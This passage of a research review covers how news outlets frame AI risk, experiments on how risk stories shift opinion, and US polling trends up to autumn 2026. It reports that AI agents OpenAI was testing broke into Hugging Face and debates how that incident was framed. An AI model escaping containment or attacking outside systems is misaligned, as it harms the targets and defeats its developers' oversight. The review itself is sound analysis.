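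Earlier British research was also mixed. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security while left-leaning ones stressed bias and privacy. A later study of British headlines about ChatGPT and AI found no strong polarisation.

In *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, Hansen (2026) examines how Fox News has talked about AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. According to Hansen, the channel mostly blames the danger on China, which it portrays as a threat to the United States, and on "the Left", which it accuses of imposing its ideology through AI. It also treats the risk as something for individuals to handle. Hansen calls this combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism.

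Each of these frames implies a different remedy: the country should build AI faster to counter the threat from China, companies should remove left-wing views from their chatbots, and individuals should be careful about scams. If Hansen is right, the idea these frames are most likely to crowd out is that a company might be liable for an unsafe product, or that a regulator should inspect it before release. Hansen's study is a close analysis of language with an openly stated political aim, so it is better evidence that these themes appear on Fox than that they dominate its airtime.

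Dan Schneider, vice-president of MRC Free Speech America, part of a conservative media watchdog, told *Fox & Friends* that AI would probably strengthen the job market but was already "excellent at censoring conservatives" (MRC Free Speech America, 2025). On Fox Business, he called AI a "growing danger" to conservative thought (Fox Business, *Expert sounds the alarm over an 'ever greater threat' to conservative thought*).

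But Fox also gives time to more general alarm. *AI out of control?* (Kurtz, 2026), a Fox News column from February, covered a tech worker's article about AI under a headline that called the article an "apocalyptic warning". The page also carried a video of Fox News Media's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, complaining of too much "doomerism" in talk about AI. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, in The Daily Wire, another right-leaning outlet, attacked the national press for repeating a departing Anthropic researcher's dire predictions without mentioning how briefly he had worked there, and pointed out that Fox had interviewed him too.

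The American right has a nearly settled position on biased chatbots, but not on the risk of human extinction from AI. This is roughly what one would expect from research on partisan channels, since each party includes both people who are enthusiastic about AI and people who worry about it.

Mitts and Raviv (2024) designed the study in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* to separate the effect of a message from the effect of whoever delivers it, which content analysis can't do. They analysed American coverage and the cues elites gave the public about AI, then ran a preregistered experiment within a representative survey. They randomly varied both what a media message said and who said it, and measured support for regulating AI. The messages covered three themes prominent in the previous year's news: racial bias in automated decisions, automation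 at work, and the social effects of language models. None covered extinction, even though the two open letters came from about that time, so the experiment is evidence about support for regulating more everyday harms.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Until then, news outlets had covered loss of control over AI mostly as a forecast, but reporters could cover this event like any other security breach.

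Researchers don't seem to have published a count of how much airtime or space the break-in received. *GenAI Governance Framing in Online News*, a dataset running from 2022 to 2026, might allow such a count for online articles, but not for television.

Luccioni and LaCroix object to describing the agents in the incident as "rogue" and "autonomous". They argue that these words made OpenAI's security failures seem like the unpredictable quirks of a machine, when ordinary product safety and corporate responsibility law would have covered the case. An editor could choose "AI agents escape and attack rival site" or "OpenAI fails to secure its test". Both headlines are alarming, but readers would probably blame the technology after reading the first and the company after reading the second.

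Both descriptions can be true, because agents can behave in ways their developer did not intend and the developer can still be at fault for failing to contain them. The choice of description also affects content analysis, since a coder would probably file the first headline under existential risk and the second under security. A count of "existential" stories in 2026 will therefore depend partly on how editors assigned blame.

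### Do the media exaggerate doom or repeat what companies say?

Critics of AI coverage tend to make one of two opposite accusations. Some say that journalists terrify the public. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* argues that news coverage often fuels panic and that existential risk "gets most of the attention". The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, jokes that no "AI panic" newspaper story is complete without a red-eyed killer robot. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complains that dystopian depictions have "far outweighed the utopian ones".

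Up to October 2024, existential risk appeared in about one in fourteen articles that mentioned any harm, contrary to the claim that it gets most of the attention. GPT-4o recorded no mention of harm in 62% of the articles that Allaham and colleagues downloaded, which suggests that the press does not mainly spread fear.

The broader claim that news coverage of AI is negative has more support in North America. Piper and Pearman used two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini, to identify the moral and rate the tone of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles stood out for morals about risk, greed, exploitation and scepticism, and 33.1% of them were negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions.

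But North American news was more negative about other subjects too. In a comparison set of articles that turned up in the search but weren't mainly about AI, 40.8% were negative. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that the caution mostly reflects a gloomy style of journalism rather than a special fear of AI.

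That conclusion is probably right, but the adjustment may exaggerate it. A real danger will itself make an article negative and cautionary, so removing the effect of tone also removes some genuine concern about AI. The comparison with other articles is stronger evidence. If editors were singling out AI for alarm, stories about it should be gloomier than other news, but they were less gloomy.

Critics of alarmism can still reasonably reply that counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. One extinction headline may reach more people than fifty reports about copyright. Freethink cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023 that found headlines were often sensational and tended to focus on warnings. Headlines could be alarming even when the articles were balanced, and many people read only the headline.

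Critics also complain that journalists repeat what companies tell them. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Columbia Journalism Review that coverage "tends to be led by what the companies say" the technology will do. AlgorithmWatch's *How Not to* recalls that many outlets ran headlines repeating a car company chief's claim that his cars had a mind. Journalists can repeat company claims without scaremongering. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia* criticises an NPR report on covert operations tied to China and other countries for citing only an OpenAI employee and OpenAI's own reports, which let the company pose as the "good guy". In a special issue on the subject, *AI Hype in Journalism* (Dodds, Mine and colleagues, 2026) traces hype to journalism's own norms as well as to the promises of a technological elite.

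Both complaints could be true if the frightening stories come from the companies, as Luccioni and LaCroix argue. In a classic moral panic, as the sociologist Stanley Cohen described it, newspapers exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn an outsider group, and the authorities crack down. Luccioni and LaCroix say that AI panic reverses the roles, because the people raising the alarm run or invest in the companies building the technology. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful and therefore valuable. It can also justify licensing rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't, and it draws attention away from harms such as pollution and surveillance.

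The headlines cited as evidence include "Sam Altman says AI will make 'bad things' happen" and one about Anthropic warning of existential risks in a filing. The pattern is real, but explaining it as marketing has several problems. Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors in securities filings, so a warning there is weak evidence of marketing. The industry is also divided, since a16z invests in AI and attacks the warnings. Another headline on the list is a call to shut AI down, which no company would choose as an advertisement. In Sweden, academics, not companies, wrote most of the opinion pieces on long-term risk. Calling the fear a panic also assumes that it exceeds the danger, and experts disagree about whether it does.

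None of the large counts can show how much coverage depends on companies, because they record which harms an article mentions but not who raised them. Measuring this would require recording whom each article quotes, who speaks first, and whether anyone without a financial interest gets to respond. AlgorithmWatch tried to use ChatGPT to analyse whether European coverage included critical voices, but the attempt failed.

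## Experiments that show people AI risk stories

To learn how a story about AI and extinction affects readers, researchers have to show it to people and question them, because article counts only describe what editors published. Several groups have done this since late 2022. The largest experiments tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing.

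### The distraction argument

*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The argument behind such complaints has roughly four steps:

1. Journalists and public figures talk a lot about extinction from AI.
2. People who hear this take the danger of extinction more seriously.
3. They can worry about only so much, so they take present harms, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, less seriously.
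4. Governments and companies then do less about those harms, because fewer people are pressing them to.

In another version of the argument, talk of extinction could displace other subjects even if no voter changed their mind, because a newspaper has one front page and a parliamentary committee has a limited number of hearings.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second and third steps in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The samples were therefore opt-in, but they were balanced by ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

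Hoes and Gilardi compared four groups. One saw five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. This question turned out to mix how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so participants in the later experiments also rated each separately. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with seeing no headlines.

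| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
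| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

These experiments give little evidence that extinction headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. Only one rating of those harms fell, their perceived impact in May, and the drop did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Judging by its reported p-value, the June estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small drop but not one as large as May's. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm.

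The second step of the distraction argument therefore holds, at least for a few minutes, but the third looks false. The fourth then fails too, because people who still take present harms seriously have no reason to put less pressure on governments.

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harm than about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. But the three ratings measured participants' beliefs, not how worried they were. Participants considered existential harm less likely than immediate harm and thought AI less capable of causing it. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd if they took the question literally, since hardly anything could have more impact than extinction.

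The version about limited space in news and politics is still untested, because survey participants can rate two dangers highly, but an editor has to pick one lead story. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

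There are reasons to doubt this version too. Up to October 2024, only about one in fourteen of the news articles that mentioned any harm from AI mentioned existential risk, so it can't have displaced much coverage of other harms, though it may have had more than its share of front pages. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the fears followed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, people campaigning on present harms and those campaigning on catastrophic ones have often benefited from each other's work, though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate.

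### Before-and-after tests from 2022 and 2023

Earlier tests were much smaller. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of existential risk, surveyed 350 Americans on Prolific in April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It divided them into seven groups of 50 and gave each group a different article or video. Before and after reading or watching it, participants ranked three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the chance that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

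| Item | Participants who put AI higher on the list afterwards | Mean rise in estimated chance of extinction (points) | Mean rise in concern | Participants who trusted the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | 8 | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| *Time* (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| *Time* (Barten and Yampolskiy) | Not stated | 4 | 1.3 | Over 80% |
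| Fox News video | About 30% | 8 | 0.7 | 62% |
| Fox News article | About 30% | 4 | 0.9 | 55% |

Trusted outlets may be more persuasive, as the Observatory suggests, but each outlet supplied a different story, so the comparison can't separate the effect of trust from the effect of content. One *Time* article raised the estimated chance of extinction nearly three times as much as the other. With 50 people in a group, the margin of error on a figure such as 48% is about 14 points, so the differences among the top four items are too small to be meaningful. In a later online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, it made hardly any difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message.

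A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. People who have just watched a report about AI wiping out humanity will naturally think of AI when asked again what could wipe out humanity. They may also guess what the researchers hope to hear. A control group that watched something unrelated would have shown how much answers change just because people are answering twice. An earlier round of ten surveys, each with 50 American or Dutch participants, had the same design. Awareness rose among 26% to 64% of those participants, depending on the item, according to *Paper Summary*.

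The Observatory also compared the answers people gave before they had seen anything. The share who named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023, an increase of 5.4 percentage points, or 78%. The Observatory reports this as growth of 178%, but 178% is the new share as a percentage of the old one. The April figure amounts to about 43 people. The Observatory thinks news about ChatGPT may explain the rise, which is plausible, but the two rounds questioned different people and neither recorded what news they had followed.

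Asking people to judge their own change of mind provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, participants spent an average of about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Participants could easily tell that the material was meant to persuade them, so they may have said it had worked to be polite.

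### Longer articles, a public talk and human-like wording

Before ChatGPT's release, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested short messages about AI in a nationally representative survey, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read a single sentence warning that it could end humanity, 58% among those who read no message, and 59% among those who read a hopeful one.

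Longer texts have larger effects. In May 2024, other researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel and gave some of them a mock news article of about 400 words. One version said AI would bring better health care, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other covered the same subjects but warned of surveillance, errors and students who no longer learn to write. A control group read only a definition of AI.

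On a seven-point scale, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on daily life by 0.80, twice as much as the positive article raised them. It also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 and increased support for federal regulation by 0.21. The positive article had no detectable effect on support for regulation. Bad news about AI therefore seems to affect opinion more than good news, though it changed people's expectations far more than their support for regulation.

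The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so it may have kept more careless participants. This difference can't explain the 1.2-point gap between readers of the two articles, because the rule applied to both groups. But the negative article was mostly about everyday harms, so the experiment is better evidence that news can change people's opinion of AI in general than that warnings of extinction can do so.

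*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much longer argument that AI could cause human extinction. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

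The median estimate among the 89 people who answered both times rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because the survey offered ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

People who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. This resembles the New Haven experiments, in which viewers who knew more about politics made more objections to the news.

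The audience was very different from the general public. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. About half of the 180 attendees didn't complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, though the answers were anonymous. There was no control group here either.

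In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing a machine as if it were a person, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects people's views of AI. Participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about chatbots or recommendation systems, in versions with and without such language. Across the two technologies, the wording made little or no difference to participants' views, including whom they held responsible when AI caused harm.

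After the Hugging Face break-in, critics feared that words such as "rogue" would shift blame from OpenAI to the machine. The result from Hou and colleagues suggests that such wording matters less than they feared, at least in one sitting. But the study used explanatory articles with no culprit, and a report of a real break-in might affect readers differently.

A separate group of 97 people read what Hou and colleagues call the "Doomsday" packet, three unedited articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is stronger because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys, and everyone got them in the same order, so harder questions in the second survey could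 explain some of that change. The results were unclear on whether people became more afraid of losing control of AI, although that is the danger most closely connected with such articles.

### Raising concern and getting people to act

A story may make people take a danger more seriously without making them sign a petition or call a politician. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, reports an October survey of 1,063 Americans on which messages would make them most likely to act. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Respondents answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the most and least compelling.

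Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that existential risk scored low because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The survey didn't test any of these explanations.

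Nuclear war is hard for this account to explain, since it also threatened everyone yet drew millions into campaigns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* replies that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. On this view, people could become as engaged with catastrophic AI risk as they were with nuclear war once they had seen a smaller disaster of the same kind.

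The ranking can't show that messages about extinction put people off, because a test in which people must pick a worst message will produce one even if all of them are persuasive. Three messages are also a small sample for a theme, and one poor message, about AI being a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for mental health. Respondents were also predicting what would move them to act, which people are not very good at. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The most compelling theme might therefore produce little political action.

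Web searches are a better sign of what people do. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The open letter and the extinction statement of 2023 had not produced a similar rise.

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines raised people's belief in the danger, but messages about extinction came last in the October survey. These results are compatible, because a message can change a belief and still be worse than others at getting people to act on it. Someone may become convinced that extinction is possible and not know what to do about it, as happened to many British viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow*.

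Present harms may also have an advantage because they have victims. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an individual victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. The most compelling story, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the only purely hypothetical one about an individual. So a danger that hasn't happened yet can still alarm people if they can picture someone suffering from it. It is harder to tell such a story about extinction, which would have no survivors and no particular victim.

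UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports an experiment by Menon and Zhang in which Americans read about the rapid development of AI models. The participants expected automation somewhat sooner and became modestly more concerned about unemployment, but their policy preferences hardly changed.

People may also want rules without fearing a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal American men and women gave continuous reactions to messages about AI. In July 2026, participants supported six safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Conservatives were warier of the general idea of "more regulation" than of specific measures.

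The July script argued that catastrophe was a real danger because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and participants took the danger much more seriously. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They also began mentioning *The Terminator* and other films, perhaps because the new script acknowledged that the risk sounded like Hollywood.

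These were small groups, and the script changed in other ways between the rounds, so the improvement may not all have come from Hugging Face. But AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* offers other evidence that authority is a weak argument. It compared arguments for AI risk and found that the appeal to expert opinion was the worst at raising people's estimates of the risk of disaster, while arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best. If these results hold more widely, a news report of one real incident may persuade more people than another letter signed by famous researchers.

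### Forced reading and immediate answers

All these researchers chose what their participants would read or hear. The Harvard audience was also self-selected. Hou and colleagues excluded people who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, and the researchers who used mock news articles removed people who skimmed. But a large part of any newspaper's audience skims, and many others never open the story. Weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, most of the people in Engagious' focus groups still didn't know about it.

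Most participants also heard only one side. The Harvard estimates rose despite Kestin's counterarguments, but the main speaker was arguing that the danger was real. In the first survey of the AI Impacts test, by contrast, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* attributes this to the counterarguments printed under each argument. An extinction story with a good reply beside it may leave readers less worried than before.

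Participants answered in the same session, and none of these researchers reported surveying them again weeks later. The effects of science articles on climate beliefs mostly faded within one autumn. Effects on opinion of an unfamiliar technology may last longer. In a two-wave experiment on stratospheric aerosol injection (spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet), positive and negative messages had lasting effects on Americans who generally knew little about it. AI is now familiar and people hear about it constantly, so the effects of stories about its risks could either fade or last.

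Almost none of the results measure salience, or how important people consider AI risk compared with other issues. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how important they considered other social issues and whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. The Observatory came a little closer by having participants compare AI with other possible causes of extinction, but voters compare it with the cost of living and health care. An extinction headline that raises AI's perceived capability for catastrophe by a quarter of a point might not change how AI ranks among voters' concerns.

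## How opinion on AI risk has moved since 2021

Experiments measure what people think minutes after reading a story. To track opinion over years, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly, and few have done so for AI. Our World in Data, a research website, notes that most surveys on the subject cover a single moment. Comparing results from different pollsters is risky because a difference in question wording can look like a shift in opinion.

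### The jump in 2023

Pew has asked Americans six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives all the results.

| Feeling | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
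| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Almost all the movement came between 2022 and 2023. Pew did the 2022 interviews in mid-December, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and the 2023 interviews between 31 July and 6 August. The share who were mainly concerned rose by 14 points in under eight months and has stayed within two points of its 2023 level since. Pew didn't ask the question in between, so the rise could have been sudden or gradual. In net terms, about two-thirds of the rise came from the group who had felt equally concerned and excited.

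The 2021 question was slightly different. According to Roser, Pew introduced it with a short definition of "artificial intelligence computer programs", which gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. Mentioning these fairly harmless uses may have made people a little less worried. Pew still reports the results as one trend. The old wording can't explain the jump, which came more than a year later, but it makes the comparison between 2021 and 2026 less exact.

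### Younger adults caught up with older ones

The percentage of people more concerned than excited about AI has been flat overall since 2023, but age groups have made large moves in opposite directions. This table shows the percentage for each age group.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
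| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026, when it passed 50% for the first time. The share of them who were mainly excited fell from 25% in 2021 to 11%. McClain and Park focus on this group, but concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by almost as much, from 59% to 47%. The two changes roughly cancel out in the national figure.

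Results for a single age group rest on fewer interviews and vary more than the total. But the fall among 50- to 64-year-olds is probably not chance, because it continued through three consecutive surveys. People moving between age groups would account for only about two points of the fall. About a fifth of those aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were in their late forties in 2023, and so belonged to a younger group that was less concerned at the time.

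In 2023, older Americans were much more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2026, the gap between the youngest and oldest groups had shrunk from 19 points to 4, so worry about AI was no longer mostly an older person's attitude.

### Fear that AI will end the human race

Since April 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked a much narrower question than Pew's, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table gives the results.

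| Interviews | Respondents | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 18% | 25% | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

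(The figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing website that reported YouGov's survey.)

Concern fell by about ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, then recovered. A poll of 1,100 people has a margin of error of about four points, so the dip is too big to be chance, and the low reading in March 2025 makes a fluke in late 2024 even less likely. But the 45% in YouGov (2026) is within the margin of error of the 46% three years earlier. In the polls that report it separately, the share who were very concerned stayed between 16% and 19%.

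YouGov's series starts too late to show whether fear of extinction jumped when Pew's figure did. But the two kinds of concern don't always move together. Between 2023 and 2025, Pew's figure hardly changed, while YouGov's fell and rose again.

YouGov ran a second poll in April 2023 because critics objected to one it had run earlier that month. The first poll asked about extinction straight after a question about pausing AI development that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov moved the pause question later, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% chose. The total was again 46%. That suggests the original order had not inflated the result, but YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects may have cancelled out. For instance, the new poll opened with questions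 about the end of humanity, which could have made people more anxious.

YouGov takes its respondents from an opt-in panel. In 2023, it picked panel members who resembled a random sample from a large government survey, but people who join such a panel may still be unusually afraid or fond of AI. If that bias stays about the same from year to year, it affects the measured level of concern but not the trend, so the rise and fall in YouGov's series is more reliable than any single figure in it.

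The second April 2023 poll gives other reasons not to take the level literally. In that poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Only 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, fewer than the 46% concerned about AI causing it, which is illogical. YouGov's explanation is that naming a specific cause makes people more likely to express concern.

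In that poll, some 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. People who used AI tools often were also more worried about extinction than people who never did (63% against 37%), perhaps partly because frequent users were younger. A few months later, Pew found the reverse age pattern for AI in daily life, with younger adults much less likely than older ones to be mainly concerned. So in 2023 many young people were apparently relaxed about using AI but worried about where it might lead, while many older people were uneasy about using it but less worried about where it might lead.

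More people are very concerned about ordinary harms than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the loss of privacy, 45% about AI replacing human jobs and 18% about the end of the human race.

### Jobs and everyday harm

Americans increasingly expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The increase was largest among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%. The Quinnipiac University Poll, whose question set no time limit, recorded a faster rise, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. CBS News reported in May 2026 that a majority expected AI to take away jobs, as a majority had over the past year.

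These are beliefs about the country. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs, and polls differ on whether that worry is growing. Quinnipiac asks employed people how concerned they are that AI may make their job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. YouGov asks workers about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut, and its figure has hardly moved, from 35% in July 2023 to 36% in spring 2026. Workers may have thought a cut in hours was realistic well before they thought AI could replace them, which would leave YouGov's figure less room to rise. The difference could also come from the samples, since Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers and YouGov does not.

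Workers' expectations for their own industry have varied more. In August 2024, YouGov found that 48% of employed Americans expected AI to reduce jobs in their industry. The share was down to 31% in June 2025 and back up to 41% by spring 2026. Whether worry appears to have risen or fallen therefore depends on which two surveys are compared.

Two pollsters also found that people had become more pessimistic about AI's general effects. The share telling YouGov that AI would be bad for society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. Quinnipiac asked about day-to-day life, and the share expecting more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Some of this increase came from people making up their minds, as the share without an answer fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by four points.

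American opinion may have kept moving after 2023 even though Pew's total stayed flat. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become far more pessimistic without changing their answer.

Opinion about regulation has moved less. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 69% of respondents thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in March 2026, 74% thought so. The share was already high in 2025, so it had little room to grow.

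### The polls of autumn 2026

Several news organisations and pollsters published poll results in September and October 2026, after a series of public warnings about AI. These included Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), published on 22 September. Pollsters tend to ask about a subject when it is in the news, so the public may have been unusually nervous about AI when these polls were taken.

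In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival. When asked which worried them more, 52% said humans using AI to do harm and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found more support for slowing down than for stopping, and more pessimism than optimism about AI.

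The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers a poll by the news agency and NORC, a research organisation, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, saying that "people relate to that."

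YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reports a poll conducted for *The Economist* from 18 to 21 September. In the poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If the three groups were about the same size, that would be a little over 40% of the public.

Anxiety about everyday harm from AI did not reach a new high, at least in Quinnipiac's polls, where the share of people expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September. Fear of extinction probably did rise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were worried, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, at 44%. Unless moderates were less worried than both groups, the national figure must have been above 44%, and it could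 easily have passed the 46% of April 2023.

### What the wording changes

Roser compared five American surveys from 2026, all with probability samples. In every one, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the gap depended on the question.

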